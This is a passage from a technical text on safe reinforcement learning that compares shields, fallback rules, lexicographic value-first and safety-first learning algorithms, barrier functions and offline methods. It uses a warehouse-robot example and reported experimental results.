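| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
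| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method misses the requirement once, by no more than the reported margin of error. The step allowances give higher returns in every task, although in theory only the safety levels can reach the best return within the overall limit. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest this is because safety levels give the agent more choices, which makes learning harder.

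### When no action passes

The value-first rule always leaves at least one action to choose from, because $A^*(s)$ is never empty, but a shield that applies a risk threshold to each action can block all of them. For example, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows an action with a risk of 0.02. In 2 runs out of 100, that action may lead to a state where failure is certain, and no action there passes the threshold. The designer has to decide beforehand what the agent should do in such a state.

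The simplest fallback is to take the safest available action. For the warehouse robot after the oil spill, that is the corridor, with a risk of 0.007. Reward matters only if several actions are equally safe.

Brorholt and colleagues relax this by allowing every action whose risk is within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the lowest. With $\kappa=0.01$, the robot can use any route with a risk of up to 0.017, so it takes the bay, which saves two steps and adds 0.003 of risk. With $\kappa=0.001$, only the corridor is allowed. The tolerance is like the slack in value described earlier, but applied to risk.

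The fallback has similar drawbacks. Each use can raise the risk by another $\kappa$ above the minimum, and without a discount the total increase has no fixed bound. The rule can also become more lenient as the situation gets worse. With $\theta=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the agent may take risks of up to 0.05 when the safest action has a risk of 0.049, but up to 0.061 when the safest action has a risk of 0.051.

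A shield can use its fallback often. Until Brorholt and colleagues' shield has some data, it rates almost every action as unsafe, so it uses the fallback for most of the first 1,000 episodes. In four of their five test problems, it mostly used the normal threshold after one or two updates. In the fifth, an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, and the shield continued to use the fallback most of the time. The final policies failed in 8.3% of episodes, although the threshold was 5%. In this problem, the designer's choice of $\kappa$ mattered more than that of $\theta$.

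In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, the backup policy takes over whenever the task policy's action fails the test, so it also acts in states where every action would fail. The backup policy doesn't have to be the safest possible, but a mediocre one makes the shield intervene more often than necessary, because the shield evaluates each action by what the backup policy would do next. The shield allows more actions as the backup policy improves.

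The task policy also has to learn from these interventions, or it may keep proposing the same blocked action. Goodall and Belardinelli give blocked actions a value of 0. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so 0 is the worst possible value. The warehouse robot loses a point at every step, so 0 would be higher than the value of any route, and the designer would have to choose a lower number.

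### A threshold on the policy's own risk

The basic shield evaluates an action by the safest possible continuation. Lee and colleagues evaluate it by what the agent will actually do afterward, because they want the true failure probability to stay within the threshold in every state where this is possible. They list four properties of an ideal policy. A state counts as safe here if the policy's own failure probability from that state is at most $\theta$, and unsafe otherwise.

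- P1: From a safe state, no policy that is at least as safe has a higher value. From an unsafe state, no policy with at least as high a value has a lower risk.
- P2: From an unsafe state, the policy has the lowest risk of all policies that behave the same way in the safe states.
- P3: Raising the threshold never lowers the policy's risk in any state, and never lowers its value in the states that are safe under the higher threshold.
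- P4: If the agent recalculates all values and risks under the policy and then applies the rule again, it gets the same values and risks.

P1 leads to a condition that resembles the value-first rule. In an unsafe state, the policy's action must have the lowest risk among the actions with $Q(s,a)\ge V(s)$, where $Q$ and $V$ are the values under this policy. If the policy is value-optimal, these are exactly the actions in $A^*(s)$, and the condition is the second stage of the value-first rule.

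But policies with lower values can satisfy the condition too. In the warehouse with the oil spill, the bay satisfies it because only the ledge and the bay are worth at least −2.71, and the bay is safer. The corridor also satisfies it because all three routes are worth at least −4.10, and the corridor is the safest. Only the ledge fails. P2 then compares the policy with all alternatives, whatever their value, so it selects the corridor. Lee and colleagues justify this by saying that safety and performance should be traded off only where the agent is safe, and that safety comes first elsewhere.

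Not every problem has a policy with property P4. In Lee and colleagues' two-state example, the agent goes left towards failure or right towards the goal, and each move succeeds with probability $p$. Going left now has a failure probability of

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}\ \text{ if it goes right on later visits, and }\ \frac{p}{1-p(1-p)}\ \text{ if it goes left again.}$$

For $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the second number is larger, and any threshold between the two makes the agent switch forever. With $p=0.7$ they are about 0.82 and 0.89, so a threshold of 0.85 causes the problem:

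| Round | Plan under the simple rule | Risk of going left | Plan with recursive constraints | Is left banned after this round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.82 | right | no |
| 2 | left | 0.89 | left | yes |
| 3 | right | 0.82 | right | yes |
| 4 | left | 0.89 | right | yes |

Both estimates are correct. Going left once and then always right has a risk of 0.82, and it ends the episode sooner than always going right. An agent with a memory could follow that plan. But Lee and colleagues want a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, partly because it is easier to explain. Such a policy must go left either every time it is in a given state or never.

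The basic shield wouldn't switch in this example, but it would settle on the wrong policy. It gives going left a risk of 0.82 and allows it permanently. The learner then goes left on every visit and fails with probability 0.89. The shield's list of allowed actions is stable because it doesn't depend on what the agent will do, which is also why the shield can't guarantee the limit.

Lee and colleagues' solution, which they call recursive constraints, is to ban an action permanently once it fails the test, as the last two columns of the table show. This works if the estimates are accurate. But estimates can be far off early in learning, and a permanent ban based on one of them could remove a good action.

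They therefore apply the bans over increasing time horizons instead of rounds of learning. At a horizon of one step, the risk of an action is its chance of immediate failure, which doesn't depend on the agent's plans. For each longer horizon, the algorithm uses the plan from the previous horizon and bans any action whose risk exceeds $\theta$. In the example, the estimated risk of going left is 0.70 for one and two steps, 0.847 for three and four, and 0.878 for five, so the algorithm bans it at five steps.

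The list of permitted actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing, and the remaining problem is an ordinary MDP. However, the risk estimates tend to be too high, because plans for shorter horizons are subject to fewer bans and so are riskier. The algorithm may therefore ban actions that would have met the threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a grid world with a cliff, where the agent moves as intended half the time and in a random direction otherwise. For a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, the simple rule kept switching between policies and wrongly classified the current one as safe. The version with recursive constraints converged and stayed within the threshold.

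### When the agent can't avoid failure

A shield cannot rank actions by failure probability if every action has a failure probability of 1. Suppose a robot has slid into a forbidden zone and can get out in two steps or in ten. Both routes have a failure probability of 1 because the robot has already failed, so even a rule that picks the action with the lowest failure probability may choose the longer route.

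*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai et al., 2023) addresses this by counting violations. In states from which the agent can avoid all violations, it maximises reward while avoiding them. In other states, it tries to get back to one of those states with as few violations as possible. The robot in the forbidden zone would therefore leave by the two-step route.

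Another difficulty is deciding how much to blame the agent for a failure it couldn't have prevented. In *Do No Harm* (2024), Vaskov and co-authors penalise only the harm the agent caused, by comparing its behaviour with a default safe policy. Suppose a robot brakes by default when a forklift approaches. In 30 runs out of 100 the forklift hits it even if it brakes, and in 2 others the forklift hits it only if it drives on. Driving on therefore has a failure probability of 0.32, but the robot has caused only 0.02 of it.

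A threshold on caused harm always leaves the agent with an option, because following the default causes no harm by definition. A threshold of 0.05 on total risk would rule out both braking and driving on, while the same threshold on caused harm allows both. But the result depends heavily on the default, and if the default policy is reckless, the threshold will allow most of what the agent does. The comparison also has to begin early enough, because otherwise a robot that drove in front of the forklift to save time could count the resulting danger as unavoidable.

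## Can the rule be learned from experience?

The two-stage procedure needs the transition probabilities and the rewards, and a designer often knows neither. An agent can estimate values and risks by trial and error. One family of algorithms has been proved to converge for the value-first order, as long as both objectives are discounted or every episode ends. Learning is difficult in practice because estimated values almost never tie and failures are often too rare to count quickly.

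### Ties between estimates

Q-learning, the best-known method for learning values without a model, keeps an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. Whenever the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. After any finite amount of experience, the estimates still contain errors, so two actions with exactly the same value look slightly different.

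In the example with states $s_0$ and $s_1$, suppose the agent estimates the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 9.97, 10.02 and 9.91. The true values are 10, 10 and 9.9. The agent keeps every action whose estimate is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the highest and then picks the least risky. Suppose that it already knows the risks:

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Kept in $s_0$ | Choice | True return | Failure probability |
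|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $b$ | $b$, then $d$ | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | $b$ | $b$, then $d$ | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.07 | $a$, $b$ | $a$ | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $c$ | 9.9 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0 or 0.02, the agent discards $a$ because of a difference that is only noise, which triples its risk without increasing its return. With a tolerance of 0.15, it also keeps $c$, which isn't optimal.

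If every estimate is off by at most $e$, two tied actions can appear up to $2e$ apart, so the tolerance must be at least $2e$ to be sure of keeping both. An action that is truly worse by $g$ can appear only $g-2e$ worse, so the tolerance must be below $g-2e$ to be sure of excluding it. A tolerance can meet both conditions only if $e<g/4$. Here $g$ is 0.1, so the errors must stay below 0.025. If the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 6,400 runs per action to bring two standard deviations of the average return down to 0.025.

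If the tolerance is too small, the agent gives up safety without gaining any value. If it is too large, the agent gives up some value in exchange for safety. A designer who is unsure may therefore prefer to err on the large side, but only slightly, because the loss of value can recur at every step.

### One table for each objective

Skalse and colleagues build this filter into a learning algorithm. The agent keeps one table of estimates for each objective, in order of priority. For the value-first rule, there is a table $\hat Q$ for reward and a table $\hat\rho$ for risk, and each step works as follows:

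1. Find the actions in the current state whose estimated value is within $\tau$ of the best. Call this set $\hat A(s)$.
2. With a small probability, take a random action to explore. Otherwise, take an action from $\hat A(s)$ whose estimated risk is lowest, again up to a tolerance.
3. Update $\hat Q$ by ordinary Q-learning.
4. Update the risk table, using only the actions that would pass the first filter in the next state:

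$$\hat\rho(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat\rho(s,a)+\alpha\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s'\in U,\\ \min_{a'\in\hat A(s')}\hat\rho(s',a')&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once the agent has learned that only $d$ is value-optimal in $s_1$, the restriction in the last step makes the estimated risk of $b$ move towards 0.30 instead of 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

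- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Every objective has a discount factor below 1, or every policy is certain to reach a terminal state.
- The learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity, but their squares don't. This also means that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state.

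As printed, the last condition fails whenever two actions tie exactly, because the smallest difference is then 0 and no positive tolerance is below it. These ties are the cases where the second objective matters. The proof still works if the condition covers only pairs of actions with different values. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the estimated values of tied actions differ by less than the tolerance and those of all other pairs differ by more, so the filter keeps exactly the value-optimal actions.

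Even in this form, the condition depends on a gap that the designer usually can't know in advance. Skalse and colleagues therefore also give a bound that holds for any tolerance $\tau$. In the long run, the policy falls short on each of the first two objectives by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. There is no such guarantee for a third objective, because an action that the filters should have excluded can have any value on that objective.

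Starting with a large tolerance and shrinking it to zero can fail if the tolerance shrinks faster than the errors, because the filter then never stops dropping tied actions. If the errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, a tolerance of $1/n$ soon becomes too small, but one of $1/n^{1/4}$ stays above them. Skalse and colleagues expect a slowly shrinking tolerance to work in practice, but they don't prove it.

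The tolerances for value and risk should also differ, since points and probabilities have different scales. A tolerance of 0.05 may suit the robot's travel time, but the same tolerance for risk would treat the ledge and the forklift bay as equally safe. The general version of the algorithm allows separate tolerances and can set each one as a fraction of the best value, which is convenient when the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards. However, a fraction leaves no tolerance when the best value is 0, as it is for a robot that has delivered its last parcel, even though many actions tie in that state.

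### From tables to neural networks

A table needs an entry for every state, so it doesn't work for a car with cameras. Skalse and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks that estimate the values, and call the result LDQN. They also adapt two standard policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly in the direction that improves its results. With value first and risk second, the adapted versions solve

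$$\min_\theta\;\rho(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\theta)\ge \hat V-\tau,$$

where $\hat V$ is the value that the agent reached when it optimised reward alone. A penalty weight rises whenever the value drops below the limit and falls otherwise. The agent doesn't have to finish the first problem before it starts the second. It works on both at once, but learns more slowly for the second objective, so that the first has settled by the time the second matters.

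Here $\tau$ limits the total loss of value instead of the loss at each state. Each version's guarantee is only as good as that of the method it adapts. The A2C version converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, though a very different policy might be better. The PPO version comes close to a global optimum under idealised assumptions, including very wide networks.

Skalse and colleagues tested these methods in 2022 on three simulated tasks, with ten runs of each algorithm per task. In all three, the agent minimised a safety cost first and maximised reward second:

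| Task | First: avoid cost from | Second: earn reward for | Cost limit for the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | moving a cart outside a safe region | keeping a pole upright on the cart | 10 |
| GridNav | entering unsafe squares | reaching a goal quickly | 5 |
| Intersection | collisions | driving through dense traffic | 1 |

They compared the results with three constrained methods. RCPO keeps the average cost below the limit, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC keeps the cost below the limit with a probability of at least 0.95.

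In CartSafe, all methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as methods that ignored the cost. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO reduced the cost further but earned less. In GridNav, where the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time, LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward, a known weakness of ranking safety above reward. The lexicographic A2C and PPO versions earned the most reward there, at a cost similar to RCPO's and VaR_AC's.

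In Intersection, every method collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, although all of them learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent optimises the second objective when the first is too hard. This is undesirable in a car, but the same effect might be more welcome under the value-first order, because an agent that can't tell which actions earn the most would keep many of them and choose the safest.

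Another test varied LDQN's tolerance in CartSafe from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The results changed gradually, so a rough choice of tolerance may be good enough in some problems. None of these experiments shows how well the methods learn the value-first order.

### Why failure probability is hard to learn

The convergence theorem doesn't cover the undiscounted failure probability of an agent that can run forever. Without a discount, the risk update isn't a contraction, so a wrong initial estimate for a state such as the dock, where the robot parks for good, stays wrong. With a table, the designer can avoid this by starting the estimates at 0, as in value iteration. The designer can't control a neural network's estimates this way, because they start at arbitrary values and training on one state changes the estimates for others.

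Failures are also rare if the agent is competent. The ledge has a risk of 0.05, but after 20 trips along it there is still a 36% chance that the robot has never fallen. Estimating a small probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 observed failures, however small the probability is. For the forklift bay, this means 10,000 trips and 100 collisions. If the risk were one in a million, it would take 100 million trips.

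A constant learning rate makes matters worse. Suppose the robot correctly estimates the risk of the bay at 0.01 and uses a learning rate of 0.1. A single collision raises the estimate to 0.109, and it takes eight trips without another collision to bring it below the ledge's 0.05. The robot may never make those trips, because the ledge now looks safer. Unless it explores, it will use the ledge until falls there raise the ledge's estimated risk above the bay's.

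### Three filters and a discount close to one

Discounting very slightly makes the risk update a contraction and keeps the result close to a probability. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) gives the agent a reward of 0.0001 for each safe step and discounts later steps by a factor of 0.9999. An agent that stays safe forever earns about 1, and one that falls at step 50 earns about 0.005. Unlike a factor of 0.9, this correctly ranks the certain fall as more dangerous than a 1% chance of an immediate crash. Information about distant failures still spreads slowly, because each round shrinks the error in the estimates by a factor of only 0.9999.

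Bozkurt and colleagues' agent first maximises the probability of obeying a safety rule, then the probability of completing a task, and finally an ordinary discounted reward. The designer writes the rule and the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid this" or "visit that cell again and again". The agent learns a table for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions within a tolerance of the best for safety, then those within a tolerance of the best for the task, and usually takes the one with the highest reward. They prove that the policy comes as close as desired to the best one if the tolerances and other settings are small enough. As with Skalse and colleagues' condition, the designer generally can't know how small they must be.

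They tested the algorithm on a grid of 5 by 6 cells, where the agent moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. The task requires the agent to reach the right-hand side, and there are two ways to get there:

| Route | Obeys the safety rule | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Through a cell where it mustn't stay for two steps in a row | 0.8 | 1 |
| Between cells that trap the agent | 1 | 0.64 |

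The safety-first agent learned to go between the traps. If the designer had merged the rule and the task into a single objective, the agent would have taken the other route, because the probability of meeting both is 0.8 there and only 0.64 between the traps. An agent that put the task first would also break the rule in one run out of five. Learning took 134 million steps (about 131,000 episodes of about 1,000 steps each) in a world of 30 cells. Final tolerances of 0.05 worked because the risks in this grid differ by much more.

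The agent also takes a random action from the twice-filtered set in 5% of steps, so it eventually completes the task instead of putting it off forever. Because the agent deviates only occasionally, it loses little discounted reward. In the test, the policy earned about 85 of a possible 88 points after it reached the rewarding cell.

This trick doesn't work for the value-first rule with undiscounted rewards. For the delivery robot, staying, going at a risk of 0.10 and taking the riskless detour are then all value-optimal. If the robot usually stays but occasionally picks one of the three at random, it eventually leaves, and it is as likely to go as to take the detour. Its risk is therefore 0.05 instead of 0, however rarely it acts at random, because the risk from rare deviations adds up.

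### Learning only whether failure is possible

It is much easier to learn whether an action can lead to failure than to learn how often it does. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, use a barrier function $B(s,a)$ with only two possible values. It is 0 if the agent can take $a$ in $s$ and then avoid failure with certainty, and $-\infty$ otherwise. Besides the reward, the agent observes a damage signal $d$, which is 1 if the step caused a failure and 0 if it didn't. It starts with $B=0$ everywhere and updates

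$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

When an action leads to failure, its logarithm becomes $-\infty$, which permanently marks the action. If every action in a state is marked, any action that leads to that state is marked too, so the marks spread backwards from the failure. The agent no longer takes marked actions, even to explore, and ends the episode early if it reaches a state where every action is marked.

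One failure is enough to rule out an action, because there is no average to estimate. Lee and colleagues' permanent bans could remove a good action because of a poor estimate, but here the agent bans an action only after seeing it fail. Each ban is permanent, so the agent can fail at most once for each state and action.

Castellano and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Q-learning in a small maze whose shortest path led through a narrow corridor, training 1,000 agents of each kind. Bumping into a wall counted as a failure and gave the Q-learning agents a reward of $-\infty$. Both kinds took about as long to learn to reach the goal. The agents with the barrier soon stopped hitting walls, but the Q-learning agents kept hitting them because 10% of their actions were random and could include ones already known to be unsafe.

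The barrier is of little use for ranking risky actions. The ledge and the forklift bay can both lead to failure, so both end up with $-\infty$, even though the ledge is five times as dangerous. Until then, their ranking depends on chance. The first fall from the ledge takes 20 trips on average and the first collision in the bay takes 100, and each option looks perfectly safe until its first failure. If every action carries some risk, as in most physical systems, the agent eventually rules out all of them. For the value-first rule, the barrier can therefore identify a value-optimal action with no risk, if there is one, but not the least risky of several dangerous ones.

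### Thresholds and agents that never arrive

Another approach replaces "as much reward as possible" with "enough reward". *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) traces it to an algorithm that Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998. The designer sets a threshold for every objective except the last, and the agent treats all values above the threshold as equal. It then uses the second objective to choose among the actions that are good enough on the first. The agent compares values below the threshold exactly, so Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as a version of theirs with a tolerance of 0. Later versions, including one by Li and Czarnecki for urban driving, allow some slack below the best value instead of using a fixed threshold.

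Thresholds give the agent more safe actions to choose from, but they don't work well with Q-learning. Vamplew and co-authors had already found one problem, when the agent receives rewards for the first objective along the way. Suppose an agent needs 10 points and has already collected 6. It needs only 4 more, but it still looks for an action with a value of at least 10, because its action values include only future rewards.

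Tercan and Prabhu found another problem, which affects tasks where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to take a good path. They demonstrate it in a maze with a reward only at the goal and penalties on certain tiles. To see why it occurs, suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The best action is worth 1 when the goal is one step away, 0.9 at two steps, and 0.81 at three.

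- With a threshold of 1, only the final step is good enough. Everywhere else the agent has to maximise the first objective, so it takes the shortest path, even over bad tiles.
- With a threshold of 0.7, an agent two steps from the goal can bump into a wall and stay where it is. That action is worth $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, which is good enough. If the way to the goal crosses a bad tile, the agent prefers the wall and never arrives.
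- Without a discount, the agent can put off the goal forever, like the delivery robot.

The problem disappears if the second objective penalises delay, which risk doesn't do.

Tercan and Prabhu therefore adjust the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then moves the parameters in a direction that improves the second. If that direction would harm the first objective, the algorithm turns it towards one that doesn't. A setting controls how cautious this correction is.

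Tests of the method used two mazes, with ten runs in each. In the first maze, the top priority was avoiding bad tiles and the second was speed, and seven runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In the second maze, the top priority was reaching the goal and the second was avoiding bad tiles, and only four runs reached that success rate, after 4,000 training episodes. Because the mazes differ, these results don't show that one order of priorities is harder to learn.

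The second maze comes closer to testing the value-first rule than any experiment by Skalse, Bozkurt, Castellano or their co-authors, all of whom put safety first. It is still not a direct test, because the first objective has a threshold and the second is a sum of penalties rather than a failure probability. The agent can also reach the goal without touching a bad tile, so it never has to choose the least risky of several dangerous routes. Saisubramanian and colleagues also put the task first, but their agent learns only the side effects and uses a model to plan the task. The warehouse with the ledge and the bay would be enough for a direct test, which needs actions with equal value but different risk, and a measure of how often the agent finds the safer one.

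### Learning from records

An agent that learns from existing records doesn't have to fail while it learns. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from a fixed dataset in two phases. The policy first learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to safer outcomes than usual. The same network is then trained with more weight on actions that earned higher rewards, while a penalty discourages it from forgetting what it learned in the first phase. In both phases, the policy has to stay close to the behaviour in the data, because the agent can't test new actions.

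This puts safety first only up to a limit, since the second phase accepts any policy whose expected cost is at most $\kappa$. The cost is a discounted total, not a failure probability. A version that handles several costs trains on them in order of importance. For example, a car could first learn to avoid collisions, then to obey traffic rules, and finally to save fuel.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost exceeds $\kappa$ by at most an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. A similar bound applies to the lost reward. To bring both errors below $\epsilon$, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to

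$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed by 10,000. A designer who wants to approximate an undiscounted failure probability needs a discount factor even closer to 1.

The proof assumes that the data cover everything the learned policy might do. If the robot in the data always took the ledge, no algorithm can learn from those data that the bay is safer. This matters for the value-first rule because a robot's operators have little reason to try every equally fast route.

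The theorem also doesn't bound the cost of the final policy, because it applies to the policy after the first phase, and the second phase then changes that policy. Yang and colleagues assume that the network keeps what it has learned about safety, and they use the penalty to encourage this. They do report fewer safety violations and better task performance than constrained methods on a standard set of offline driving and robotics problems.

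### Accidents during training

A safe final policy doesn't imply safe learning. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms don't guarantee safety during training. Their convergence conditions make accidents unavoidable, because the exploration probability must fall to 0 so slowly that its sum over time is infinite. The agent therefore tries every dangerous action infinitely often.

In practice, designers stop training at some point or keep a small, constant amount of exploration. Suppose the warehouse has a fourth route, long and useless, that passes an open lift shaft, and the robot falls into the shaft on 40 out of 100 runs along it. If the robot picks one of the four routes at random on 5% of its trips, it takes this route on 1.25% of all trips. That alone causes a fall on one trip in 200, half the accident rate of using the forklift bay every time.

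Castellano and colleagues' barrier limits the number of such accidents, but the agent still has to experience each kind at least once. Learning from recorded data causes no new accidents, but the data only cover accidents that somebody has already had. A simulator requires no real accidents, past or new, if it represents the dangers correctly.

The value-first order makes safe exploration especially hard. A safety-first agent can drop an action once it knows that another is safer, but a value-first agent has to keep trying the more dangerous action, because it may turn out to be the only value-optimal one, and the rule would then require it. The designer can add a shield that blocks the most dangerous actions from the start. But the agent then never finds out what the blocked actions are worth, so it learns the least unsafe of the best actions that the shield allows.
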